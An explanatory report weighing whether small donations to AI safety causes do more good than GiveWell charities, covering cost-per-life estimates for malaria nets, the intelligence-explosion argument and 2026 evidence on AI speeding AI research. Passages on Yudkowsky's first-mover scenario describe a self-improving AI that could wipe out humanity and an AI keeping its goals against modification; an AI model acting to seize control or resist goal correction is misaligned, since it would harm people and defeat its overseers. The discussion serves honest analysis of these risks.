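# Can a small donation to an AI cause do far more expected good than a donation to other charities?

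## What is being compared when one charity is said to do more good than another?

Charity evaluators rank charities by how much good each does per dollar. The best known, GiveWell, is an American nonprofit that recommends a few health programmes in poor countries and publishes the calculations behind its choices. Some donors and philosophers think gifts to AI causes, meaning charitable or political work intended to make advanced AI go well, could do far more good per dollar. They argue that there may be an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI, so that each advance speeds up the next. They reason that whatever shapes such a period would shape the whole world, so a cheap project that improves it slightly could be worth more than a great many malaria nets. Critics dispute how likely this is, and some who accept the odds doubt that another thousand dollars would change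 them.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority today, or the main one. When longtermists evaluate a project to prevent extinction, they count both the roughly eight billion people now alive and everyone who might live after them. But a donor can reject longtermism and still think an AI cause does more good per dollar, if the benefit to people alive now is large enough.

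### Expected, counterfactual and marginal good

Nobody knows in advance what a gift will do, so the comparison has to use expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A gift with a 1% chance of saving 100 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of one life. Harms count as negative values, so if the same gift also has a 1% chance of causing 40 deaths, its expected value drops to 0.6 lives.

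Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with a donation and what would have happened without it. If a donor pays for 100 nets and someone else would have paid for 60 of them anyway, the counterfactual impact is 40 nets. In May 2026 GiveWell approved its largest grant ever, $276 million for the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) to supply insecticide-treated nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The money will buy 92 million nets, but according to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May 2026)* (2026), only about 46 million more nets will reach people than without the grant. The Global Fund, the world's largest malaria funder, would otherwise have spent about $115 million on buying and delivering nets, and can now spend that sum on delivery alone.

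Marginal impact is the good done by the next dollar, as opposed to the average dollar already spent. GiveWell (2021) illustrates it with an imaginary mosquito-net programme in Nigeria. The first $1 million goes to the areas with the most malaria and saves 200 lives, at $5,000 each. Another $2 million goes to areas with less malaria and saves 250, at $8,000 each. The average over the $3 million is about $6,700 a life, but someone who gives after the first $1 million pays $8,000.

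### What it costs to save a life with nets

GiveWell currently recommends four charities. Its *Our Top Charities* page lists the average cost per life saved for grants from 2022 to 2024: $3,500 for vitamin A supplements from Helen Keller Intl, $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine from Malaria Consortium, $4,500 for payments from New Incentives to Nigerian caregivers who have infants vaccinated, and $5,500 for mosquito nets from the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF).

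A net costs about $6, so the $5,500 takes some explaining. GiveWell (2021) works through an older grant, for Guinea in 2020, when $4,500 bought 1,001 nets:

- People put about 79% of delivered nets to use, which leaves 795.
- Each net in use covers 1.8 people on average, so the nets protect 1,431 people.
- In a group of that size and make-up, about 12 people would die each year from any cause. Studies of nets imply that the nets bring this down to about 11.4.
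- The saving of 0.6 deaths a year, over the 2.1 years for which the nets give cover, comes to 1.3 lives.
- Other funders respond to the gift by moving some of their own money out of nets. Allowing for that cuts 1.3 lives to 1.0.

Most of the money protects people who would have survived anyway, which is why a cheap and effective product costs thousands of dollars per life saved.

The Congolese grant gives a figure for 2026. GiveWell expects it to avert 67,000 deaths, and dividing $276 million by that number gives about $4,100 a death. Put another way, it takes roughly 690 additional nets, at $6 each, to avert one death. This is cheaper than AMF's recent average mainly because malaria is so deadly there. GiveWell estimates that 8.4% of Congolese children die before the age of five and that malaria contributes to 56% of those deaths. (It attributes 35.5% to malaria directly and adds 0.569 indirect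 deaths for every direct one.)

The evidence for the effect of the nets is stronger than the evidence for the death counts. GiveWell estimates from a 2018 systematic review of net studies by Pryce and colleagues that a year of effective protection cuts a child's risk of dying from malaria by 24% to 56%, depending on the place. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* describes a local check on this effect. Congolese provinces hand out nets at different times, so researchers compared neighboring households on opposite sides of a provincial border, where only one side had recently received nets. They found that net campaigns reduced both malaria infections and child deaths overall.

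GiveWell's calculation of the cost per life in Guinea leaves out the non-fatal bouts of malaria that nets prevent and the extra money that healthier children may earn as adults. Its models also don't cover how well a charity copes with unexpected events, or the value of waiting and keeping options open. GiveWell's staff weigh those separately.

GiveWell needs a common unit to compare outcomes such as averting a death and raising someone's income. It measures charities against the good done by giving cash to very poor people, counting only the increase in what they consume. GiveWell calls this its "benchmark", but this report calls it the cash yardstick and uses "GiveWell benchmark" for the cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's recommended health charities, which donors to AI causes claim to beat. One unit of value on the cash yardstick is a doubling of consumption for a person living on $2.15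 a day, and a dollar given as cash produces about 0.003 units. GiveWell rates the Congolese grant at about 16 times that, so the $4,100 that averts one death in Congo does about as much good as 200 such doublings. This exchange rate comes from moral judgments about how much a life is worth against income, which no trial could settle, and GiveWell invites readers to substitute their own.

GiveWell calls its cost-effectiveness numbers "extremely rough" and advises against taking them literally. For the Congolese grant, the 25th and 75th percentiles of its estimate are 5.4 and 20.8 times the cash yardstick, a nearly fourfold spread. If all of that spread came from uncertainty about deaths averted, the cost per death averted would run from about $3,200 to about $12,200. The best guess of 16 is much nearer the top of that range than the bottom, so within the range the true value could fall further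 below the best guess than above it. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* reports that staff looking for faults in their own work found they had underestimated how many people would get nets without the campaigns. Correcting this counterfactual estimate cut estimated cost-effectiveness by 20–25%, even though the programme is one of the most closely studied in charity.

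### What $1,000 buys in an AI cause

At the Congolese price, $1,000 given to AMF buys about 165 additional nets and averts about a quarter of a death in expectation. There are several kinds of AI cause, and the effect of the same gift to each is harder to express in those terms.

- Technical safety research looks for ways to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and to catch them when they do not. Salaries and computing are large costs. MATS, a research fellowship in the field, pays its fellows $6,400 a month and gives those on technical tracks up to $16,000 a month of computing. At those rates $1,000 covers less than five days of one fellow's stipend, or about two days of computing at the ceiling.

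- Training brings new people into the field. MATS supports 100 fellows twice a year and, when raising money for its 2026 programmes, put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. So $1,000 buys about one forty-first of a fellow. This is at least a price for the next place, where most such figures are averages. MATS also reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety, though some of them would surely have done so without it.

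- Policy work and advocacy cover the analysts who draft rules for AI and the campaigners who press governments to adopt them. The main cost is again people's time. If an analyst costs $150,000 a year, to take a round number, $1,000 buys less than two working days.

- Public communication tries to inform voters, officials and possible recruits. Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, estimated in September 2025 that good channels deliver 150 to 300 "quality-adjusted" viewer-minutes per dollar. That makes 2,500 to 5,000 hours of viewing for $1,000.

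The last of these is the closest to a GiveWell-style price. Chen and Abramovitch multiplied each channel's views by the length of its videos and the share of each video that people watch. They then multiplied the result by scores for how influential the audience is, how well the video conveys its message, and how much the evaluator agrees with that message. The agreement score runs from −1 to 1. For comparison, they estimated that paying people the average world income to watch would buy about 10 viewer-minutes per dollar, which makes the good channels look cheap.

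These numbers are uncertain, though. One creator whom Chen and Abramovitch ranked replied that their viewing figures for him were wrong by an order of magnitude, that their figures for his costs were also wrong, and that the correct result for his channel was 389 adjusted minutes per dollar, not 18. The scores are largely subjective, as Chen and Abramovitch say of the third in particular. They also note that they measured average cost-effectiveness, whereas a donor would want the marginal figure. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, a reply, argues that minutes watched are a poor unit of measurement if the aim is to get people to act.

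That objection applies to much more than video. A net is also only a means, but field studies link nets to fewer deaths, and GiveWell can check that link against household surveys. No comparable study links an hour of viewing, or a fellow's month of research, to the chance that advanced AI goes well, so anyone comparing an AI cause with AMF has to estimate that last step by judgment. Chen and Abramovitch, who think the field should try harder to make such estimates, found that AI safety funders rarely publish any cost-effectiveness calculation.

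### How much better is "outsized"?

GiveWell's *How We Work, #1* (2023) compares a programme that saves a life for $50,000 with one that saves a life for $5,000, which is roughly GiveWell's estimate for its top charities. The second does ten times as much good with the same gift. AI causes should be compared in the same way. An AI cause does far more good if the next dollar given to it has at least ten times the expected value of a dollar given at the GiveWell benchmark.

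Setting the threshold for "far more" at ten times is a choice, and some supporters of AI causes claim much larger multiples. But a much smaller multiple would mean little, since the middle half of GiveWell's own range for a single bed-net grant spans a factor of nearly four. If the benchmark is $5,000 per life saved, doing ten times as much good means saving one life, or doing something of equal worth, for every $500. A $1,000 gift would have to save two lives in expectation. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, lowering its probability by one in four billion would be enough, so the claim is not absurd on its face.

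What a multiple is measured against matters as much as its size. "Ten times GiveWell" could mean ten times the cash yardstick, which the Congolese nets already beat. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. It helped pay for those nets but rates its health grants on a different scale, on which it set its minimum at about 1,000 in July 2026.

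An extra dollar may also do less good than the benchmark implies. GiveWell tries to fund everything it finds above a minimum level of cost-effectiveness, and as it came to expect more money in 2026, it lowered that level from 8 to 6 times the cash yardstick (GiveWell 2026). An extra dollar may therefore go to something nearer 6 than 16. Based on the Congolese figures, 6 corresponds to about $11,000 per death averted. *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history*, a commentary on the net grant, makes a similar point about AMF: the charity is not "full", but its next project may be somewhat less cost-effective than the one GiveWell has just funded. So $5,000 a life is a fairly demanding standard for AI causes.

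The claim that a donation to an AI cause does more good than other donations is often confused with the weaker claim that AI matters greatly. If advanced AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, that is 800 million deaths in expectation, but a $1,000 donation might not change the 10% at all. Similarly, malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, but a badly run malaria charity can waste every dollar it receives.

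The other claim is that AI work does a lot of good on average. Suppose donors have spent $100 million on some AI cause and saved 200,000 lives in expectation. The average cost is $500 a life, a tenth of the $5,000 benchmark. But suppose the first $10 million paid for a few projects that account for 190,000 of those lives. The other $90 million saved 10,000 lives at $9,000 each, and a donor who arrives today with $1,000 would probably do more good by buying nets.

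## Why would an intelligence explosion let a small project have global effects?

A mosquito net covers about two people for about two years, so there is a limit to what $1,000 of nets can do. Supporters of AI causes think the same $1,000 could help to change what happens to everyone. Their reason is that self-improving AI would be extremely powerful later on and, at the start, still open to influence. Writers have put the argument in different ways since the 1960s, but it comes down to five premises:

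1. Power. AI systems that improve AI, or the people who direct them, will come to have more control over the world than everyone else combined.
2. Early conditions. What happens then depends on how people designed the first of these systems, or on the circumstances at the time, such as who was in charge and under what rules.
3. Permanence. The outcome lasts, because nobody is later in a position to reverse it.
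4. Tractability. A project of limited size can change those early conditions, and its backers can tell beforehand which change would be an improvement.
5. Neglect. Few people are trying, so the next dollar pays for something that would not have happened anyway.

People who argue about AI charities often defend one of these premises and then draw a conclusion that needs several.

| Conclusion | Premises it needs |
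|---|---|
| Advanced AI matters a great deal | Power |
| Early choices about AI matter a great deal | Power, early conditions |
| Those choices matter for the far future | Power, early conditions, permanence |
| A small project could affect the whole world | Power, early conditions, tractability |
| The next dollar to such a project does far more good than a dollar spent on nets | Power, early conditions, tractability, neglect |

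The last two rows omit permanence because a donor who cares only about people alive today doesn't need it. Preventing a catastrophe that would kill those people matters to this donor regardless of what the world is like in a thousand years. Longtermists do need permanence, since most of the value in their estimates comes from later generations.

None of the premises has to be certain. Suppose the donor who counts only living people gives each of the other four an even chance, assuming the ones before it are true. The probability that all four hold is then 1 in 16. To beat the benchmark tenfold, a $1,000 gift needs to cut the risk of catastrophe by one in four billion. If it can reduce the risk only when all four premises hold, it needs to cut it by one in 250 million in those cases, which is still a very small change. So the argument can survive considerable doubt about each premise, but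 it fails if money cannot change the early conditions at all, however large the stakes are. In 2009, Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, a charity founded in 2000 to work on self-improving AI, tried to work out what a donation would achieve.

### From Good's last invention to Yudkowsky's first mover

The premise about power comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he predicted that a good enough machine would design a better one and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought this might bring utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

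Good's best-known statement on the intelligence explosion, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Humanity would then never need to invent anything again, Good argued, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

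Good wanted people to build an ultraintelligent machine soon, which is close to the opposite of the advice donors to AI causes now hear. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had guessed that it would arrive in 1978, wanted a single machine controlled by the United Nations, and thought that it would be "cheap at the price".

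Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, came closer to the modern argument in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He thought that competition would make superhuman intelligence impossible to prevent, but that people could still set the initial conditions. He compared it to an avalanche, which a small nudge can trigger, and added that the right nudge may not be clear.

I think this caveat matters more than Vinge's brief mention of it suggests.

 

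An outcome that depends on small causes is easy to change but hard to change in the way one intends. A skier can start an avalanche, for example, but can't choose which houses it hits. The tractability premise has two halves because a donor needs to be able both to change the outcome and to choose the direction of the change.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, used these ideas to argue for a small project. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) sorted ways of reducing risk by how many people must cooperate. A local strategy needs only enough talent, will and money in one place to complete a particular task. A majoritarian strategy needs most of a large group, such as voters or countries, to go along. A unanimous strategy fails if even one person or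 small group defects, and he considered it hopeless. He noted that raising $100 million is hard, but much easier than achieving global political change, which takes decades and more than one person's working life.

Yudkowsky thought that which strategies could work depends on how AIs would fare against each other, which people can't control. If a majority of friendly AIs could hold off a hostile minority, it would be enough to make most AIs friendly, perhaps with laws requiring researchers to report their safety measures. If any hostile AI could destroy the world and no friendly AI could prevent it, every builder would have to succeed every time, and humanity would be doomed. Yudkowsky planned for a third case, which he called a first-mover effect, where the first AI to pass some threshold of self-improvement could either wipe out humanity or protect it from all later AIs. As a precedent,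 he cited humans, who differ only slightly from chimpanzees but developed language and technology first.

A first-mover effect makes a global problem small enough that a charity could take it on. Someone has to build a safe AI only once, in one place, but it has to work on the first try and arrive before a less careful competitor's. Yudkowsky called this technical challenge extremely difficult. He thought sharp jumps in AI's intelligence were likely, but that even if they never came, the same technical work would still help a majoritarian strategy, which needs most people but not all to cooperate. Much of the case for a small team depends on those jumps, which many AI researchers doubt will happen.

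An AI's first design might no longer matter after the AI had rewritten itself many times. Yudkowsky argues by analogy that its goals would tend to last. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not now want people killed. Likewise, an AI that understood the effects of changing its own goals would tend to keep the ones it had. If so, early conditions would have lasting effects. The analogy fits an AI with settled goals and good foresight about its own modifications. An AI with less settled goals or poorer foresight might lose its original goals as it rewrote itself, including any good ones that a charity had paid for.

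### The case put to donors

By 2010 the Singularity Institute described its job as broader than building an AI. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) said of the Institute, "We are too small to carry out all the needed research ourselves". The Institute wanted to "seed" research that others would continue, and favored work whose benefits would compound over time. This included the theory of AIs that keep stable goals while modifying themselves, the safe emulation of human brains, models of AI risk, and better institutions, including ways for countries to avoid an AI arms race.

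They favored compounding work because they thought people would find it easier to learn how to reduce the risks as advanced AI came closer. This supports early spending on people and basic ideas, but it also means that the first donors knew the least about what would help. Yudkowsky and colleagues compared human intelligence to the first molecule that could copy itself, which was crude but mattered because it was first. They thought the first self-improving AIs might have a lasting effect on later civilizations for much the same reason.

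The Institute's fundraisers put the argument more strongly. In the winter of 2010–11, Michael Anissimov's appeal, the *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, addressed readers interested in "optimal philanthropy", meaning the greatest expected benefit to humanity per dollar. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, and Edwin Evans, who ran a software startup, had promised to match gifts up to $125,000. Tallinn said he supported the Institute because "we have only one shot at getting the transition right", and concluded that the importance of its work could not be overestimated.

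That conclusion does not follow. Having only one chance to get the transition right makes it important, but the Institute's work is important only if it makes a good outcome more likely. The same gap appears in the comments below the appeal, where one reader announced a gift of $13,200 and a student gave $100. One commenter pointed out that anyone who thinks giving the Institute $10,000 is a good idea must already believe that the gift does much more good than saving a child's life in a poor country. The commenter was unconvinced of this but would not call someone irrational for believing it.

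*The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) quotes Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, on tractability and neglect. He asked "Where can a small amount make a big difference?" and described support for the Institute's work as highly leveraged giving. He also praised the staff for what they had done "on a shoestring budget". In support, the appeal lists achievements since the start of 2010, including seven research papers, several conferences and help for the philosopher David Chalmers with a paper that set off a wide academic discussion. These achievements show that the Institute produced a lot for its money, but they don't establish whether it made a good outcome more likely. The Institute still planned to publish documents in the coming year making the case for existential risk reduction as optimal philanthropy.

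Both appeals offered to match gifts dollar for dollar, and the second invited readers to "double your impact". Matching doubles a donor's impact only if the matching donors would otherwise have kept their money or spent it on something worthless.

### Building, seeding and steering

These texts describe three different things a small project could do. A small team could build the first safe AI, a small grant could start a field of research that then grows, or a small effort could influence the decisions companies and governments make about AI that they themselves are funding. These ideas have long coexisted. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, an early strategy series on the forum LessWrong, listed forming a team to build safe AI alongside raising awareness and studying how to confine AI systems.

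Yudkowsky still favored building in 2013, when he said in Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* that civilization did not seem to be handling the problem, so the mission was "just go do it". (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was called the Singularity Institute until that year.) The strategy was to gather people who could map out the theoretical problems and find the money to pay them. This made sense if, as Yudkowsky and colleagues suspected in 2010, powerful AI was mainly a software problem that required new insight, which a dozen brilliant people might have even if a large company missed it.

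Companies have since reached the frontier largely by using far more computing. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the computing used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5 times a year since 2010. Over fifteen years, that rate multiplies the starting amount about six billion times. Chips also became cheaper over that period, but by a far smaller factor. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the next limits to include the supply of electricity and chips. A charity hoping to raise $250,000 in a summer, including matching funds, cannot compete with companies on computing.

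A discovery that made most of this computing unnecessary could make the idea plausible again. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that, on some measures, language models learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than people do, so there seems to be plenty of room for better methods. But a large company that learned of the discovery could use it on far more hardware, so the small team would keep its lead only while the discovery stayed secret.

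A donor can help seed a field without outspending the companies. Suppose ten people work in a field that doubles every two years because each of them attracts and trains newcomers. After ten years there are 320. If a grant adds an eleventh person at the start, there are 352, so the grant has added 32 people. But if the field grows because AI is in the news, the newcomers would have come anyway, and the grant has added only one. Real fields grow for both reasons, and it is hard to tell afterwards how much each contributed.

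Compounding also takes time. If the field already has 1,000 people and will double only twice more before an intelligence explosion, one extra person becomes four at most. A donor who wants the multiplier that was available in 2010 therefore has to look for parts of the field that still have very few people. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a few, such as legal protections for AI systems that might be conscious, which they say almost nobody has tried to think through.

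A small project can steer work that other people fund. AI developers write model specifications, documents that set out how an AI should behave, and MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to work out in advance what rules these should contain for rare, high-stakes cases. For example, a president might order an AI to do something that conflicts with the constitution, and someone has to decide how sure the AI must be of the conflict before it refuses. A few researchers could spend a year on that problem. If a leading company adopted their answer, and its training methods worked, every copy of its model would follow it. This is probably the clearest way for a project costing a few hundred thousand dollars to have global effects. But the company would have written some rule anyway, so the researchers' counterfactual impact is only the difference between their rule and that one.

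### Many early decisions instead of one

Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, have given the most developed recent version of the argument. They expect an intelligence explosion to bring a series of hard-to-reverse decisions about new weapons, who holds power, how digital minds are treated and who owns resources in space. They argue that the outcome depends on these decisions as well as on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend.

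The decisions would come quickly because AI would speed up research. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the total research effort of AI systems is growing at least 25-fold a year, against about 4% for human researchers. In their model, a century of technological progress fits into a decade if total research effort grows about 600-fold over that decade. If the last century had happened at that pace, they write, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to reply to Khrushchev's ultimatum. Technology would speed up much more than elections, negotiations or human thought.

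MacAskill and Moorhouse think an intelligence explosion is more likely than not this century, but their argument assumes less about it than Yudkowsky's did. It requires only that power shifts quickly and that some of the results last, not that a single AI takes control of everything. They describe several ways this could happen. A ruler with an army and civil service of loyal AIs would no longer depend on human supporters, who can change their minds. Countries could sign AI-enforced treaties that lasted even after both sides regretted them. The first to claim resources in space could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

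The argument is easier to believe if the future depends on many decisions, but any one project then has less effect. In Yudkowsky's first-mover case, a single success would settle the future. With many decisions, a project may succeed on one while the others go badly, and a small charity has to compete with governments, companies and their lobbyists for influence over each.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also answer an objection that would rule out most of this work. If superintelligent AI turns out to be misaligned, the objection goes, nothing else will matter, and if it is aligned, it can solve the remaining problems better than people can today. Either way, donors should pay only for alignment. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some subjects. They see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, for example, which they expect to arrive late in the process. But they give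 several reasons why other work can't wait:

- Some dangers come early. People could use AI to seize a country before anyone has a superintelligence to consult, and would then control whatever superintelligence came later.
- Some preparations are slow. Treaties take years to negotiate, and politicians and chief executives usually hold their posts for years.
- Some rules set precedents. The last major international agreement on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and governments may soon negotiate another.
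- Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of having them all. Once one of them has superintelligence, it has no reason to share.

The last of these shows both the appeal and the difficulty of steering. A few lawyers could draft such a bargain for less than the price of a house. Getting two rival governments to sign it and trust each other to keep it is much harder, and more money for drafting might not help. Some attempts at steering could also backfire. *How to make the future better* proposes that democracies outside the United States take a larger role in making advanced chips, or that countries develop human-level AI through a multilateral project, but warns that such steps could feed an arms race.

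MacAskill and Moorhouse treat uncertainty as a reason to start early. They describe much of the preparation as "low-cost when it is not needed" and compare it to home insurance, which nobody can buy once the house is on fire. The comparison answers doubts about whether an intelligence explosion will happen, since it is sensible to insure against a fire that probably won't occur. It is less helpful with doubts about whether the preparation would work. An insurer owes a known sum after a fire, but a draft treaty or a briefing for officials may achieve nothing even if the explosion comes. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not estimate what any of their proposals would cost or how likely it is to work, and a donor would need both numbers to compare a proposal with bed nets.

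## What is left of the argument if AI advances slowly, or in many places at once?

The case for a small project assumes that self-improving AI will give its owners, or the AI itself, more power than everyone else combined. That assumption could fail in two ways. Each improvement might be so much harder than the last that progress stays slow. Or progress might become very fast in many companies and countries at once, leaving none of them far ahead. Either outcome would change what a donor could achieve, though some projects would lose much more of their value than others.

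### When progress feeds on itself

Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of chips. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so research speeds up. But the easiest discoveries come first, so each further improvement takes more work. Forecasters compare these two effects using a number called r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. Software efficiency is how much AI work a given amount of computing can do. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1.

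Each doubling of cumulative effort takes twice as much new work as the doubling before it. If efficiency has more than doubled in the meantime, the AI researchers finish that work sooner than they finished the last lot. If it has less than doubled, they take longer. Here are both cases, starting from a first doubling that takes a year:

| Doubling of cumulative effort | New work needed | Time if r = 1.5 | Time if r = 0.5 |
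|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 unit | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 2 units | 8.5 months | 17 months |
| Third | 4 units | 6 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 8 units | 4.2 months | 34 months |

With r at 1.5, software is 64 times as efficient after a little over two and a half years. With r at 0.5, it is only four times as efficient after seven years. If r stayed at 1.5 forever, software efficiency would double infinitely many times in about three and a half years. That is impossible, so r must fall at some point, and the important question is how far AI advances before then.

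Forethought, the research group that published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, has done much of the work on estimating r. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson looked at how quickly past research improved AI algorithms and concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Later that year, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimated r at about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, progress accelerates gently, and the time per doubling halves after five doublings of effort. The range also includes values at which progress fades. Davidson and Houlden thought it about 60% likely that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about 20% likely that it would compress more than ten.

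The table leaves out two bottlenecks that Eth and Davidson discuss. One is that training a new system from scratch takes months. If a training run takes three months, the r = 1.5 column no longer leaves enough time for one by the sixth doubling, which is supposed to take about two months.

The other bottleneck is computing power for experiments. Suppose researchers and experiments matter equally, so that doubling both doubles the pace of research, but doubling the researchers alone raises it only 1.4-fold. Then an r of 1.5 is no longer enough, and r would have to exceed 2. At 1.5, each doubling of effort makes software 2.8 times as efficient, which gives 2.8 times as many AI researchers. They do only about 1.7 times as much research, while the work needed has doubled.

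Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips can support more of them. This helps if small experiments reliably predict what will happen in a large system. If many improvements only show up at a larger scale, researchers will have to wait for more chips.

### Thorstad's case against a singularity

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the claim that growth will keep accelerating until machines far surpass people is extraordinary and needs unusually good evidence. He thinks supporters haven't supplied it. One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. Economists have estimated that keeping up the historical rate of progress in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He also points to bottlenecks, physical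 limits, and cases such as chess, where exponentially more computing has produced only steady gains in performance, as it often does.

The chip figure is less damaging than it looks. An 18-fold increase is about four doublings of research effort. Over the same four decades or so, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times, which makes roughly five doublings of output for each doubling of effort. Ideas did become much harder to find, and the ratio still stayed far above 1. So diminishing returns alone can't tell anyone whether the feedback in AI software will fade. (Nor does the chip record show that it won't, since software may be a harder field to keep improving.)

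Thorstad's point about performance is harder to answer. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, but it doesn't make any of them twice as clever, and a thousand average mathematicians might never find a proof that a brilliant one would. The donor's argument can still hold, because a company with hundreds of millions of fast, competent AI workers might gain overwhelming power even if none of them was a genius. The demand for extraordinary evidence also has less force against a donor who gives an intelligence explosion a 10% chance than against someone who forecasts one.

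### Hanson and Yudkowsky on who pulls ahead

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, accepts that AI could bring extremely fast growth. Judging from the shifts to farming and to industry, he thought another such shift might make the world economy double every few weeks. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, he denied that one small team would produce this growth. He argued that innovation consists mostly of many small improvements, made by firms that buy from each other, copy each other and hire each other's staff. A team with a slightly better AI would still depend on everyone else's tools and knowledge, and its own advances would leak to other firms.

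Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to rewrite itself would not need to trade for most of what it lacked. He also doubted that rivals could easily take a component from one AI and fit it into another with a different design. If he is right about both, gains would accumulate in the project that made them.

Events so far favor Hanson on how AI would reach its present level, since several large companies got there by spending heavily on similar methods, but secrecy favors Yudkowsky. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks rivals could use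 what it knows, as Hanson would expect, but also that it can keep them from learning it, at least for a while.

Who pulls ahead may depend on what drives the progress. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish between AI that improves only software, AI that also designs better chips, and AI that automates the whole supply chain, including chip factories. They expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one company or country, because it needs no new factories. An explosion involving the whole supply chain would draw in many countries and industries, and would probably start more gradually. It could happen even if the software feedback fades.

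### How much AI research AI was doing in late 2026

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that it now doubles about every 3.6 months and reaches up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The trend is more reliable than the individual numbers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way.

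Models do much worse at research that calls for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the feedback condition assumes that AI can do all of the research. If people still have to choose the questions, the research can go only as fast as they choose them.

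OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks its researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that some of this increase may come from researchers learning what to delegate. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, but only 25% for writing the code that serves finished models.

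Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses these records to argue that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI's agents achieve on real work, and 41 times as long as those Google's achieve. Some gap is expected because real tasks are messier than test tasks, but one this large is a good reason not to read "27 hours" as a description of what an AI researcher can do unsupervised.

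The most direct evidence on acceleration is METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up. The assessment had no control group, and readers can't check the redacted evidence.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI would have to multiply researchers' labor for this to be true. (She works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Progress comes from more computing for training as well as better algorithms, so if better algorithms alone have doubled its pace, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Better algorithms in turn depend on experiments as well as labor. If the two matter equally, AI must have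 multiplied the labor by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra then raises her guess to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12.

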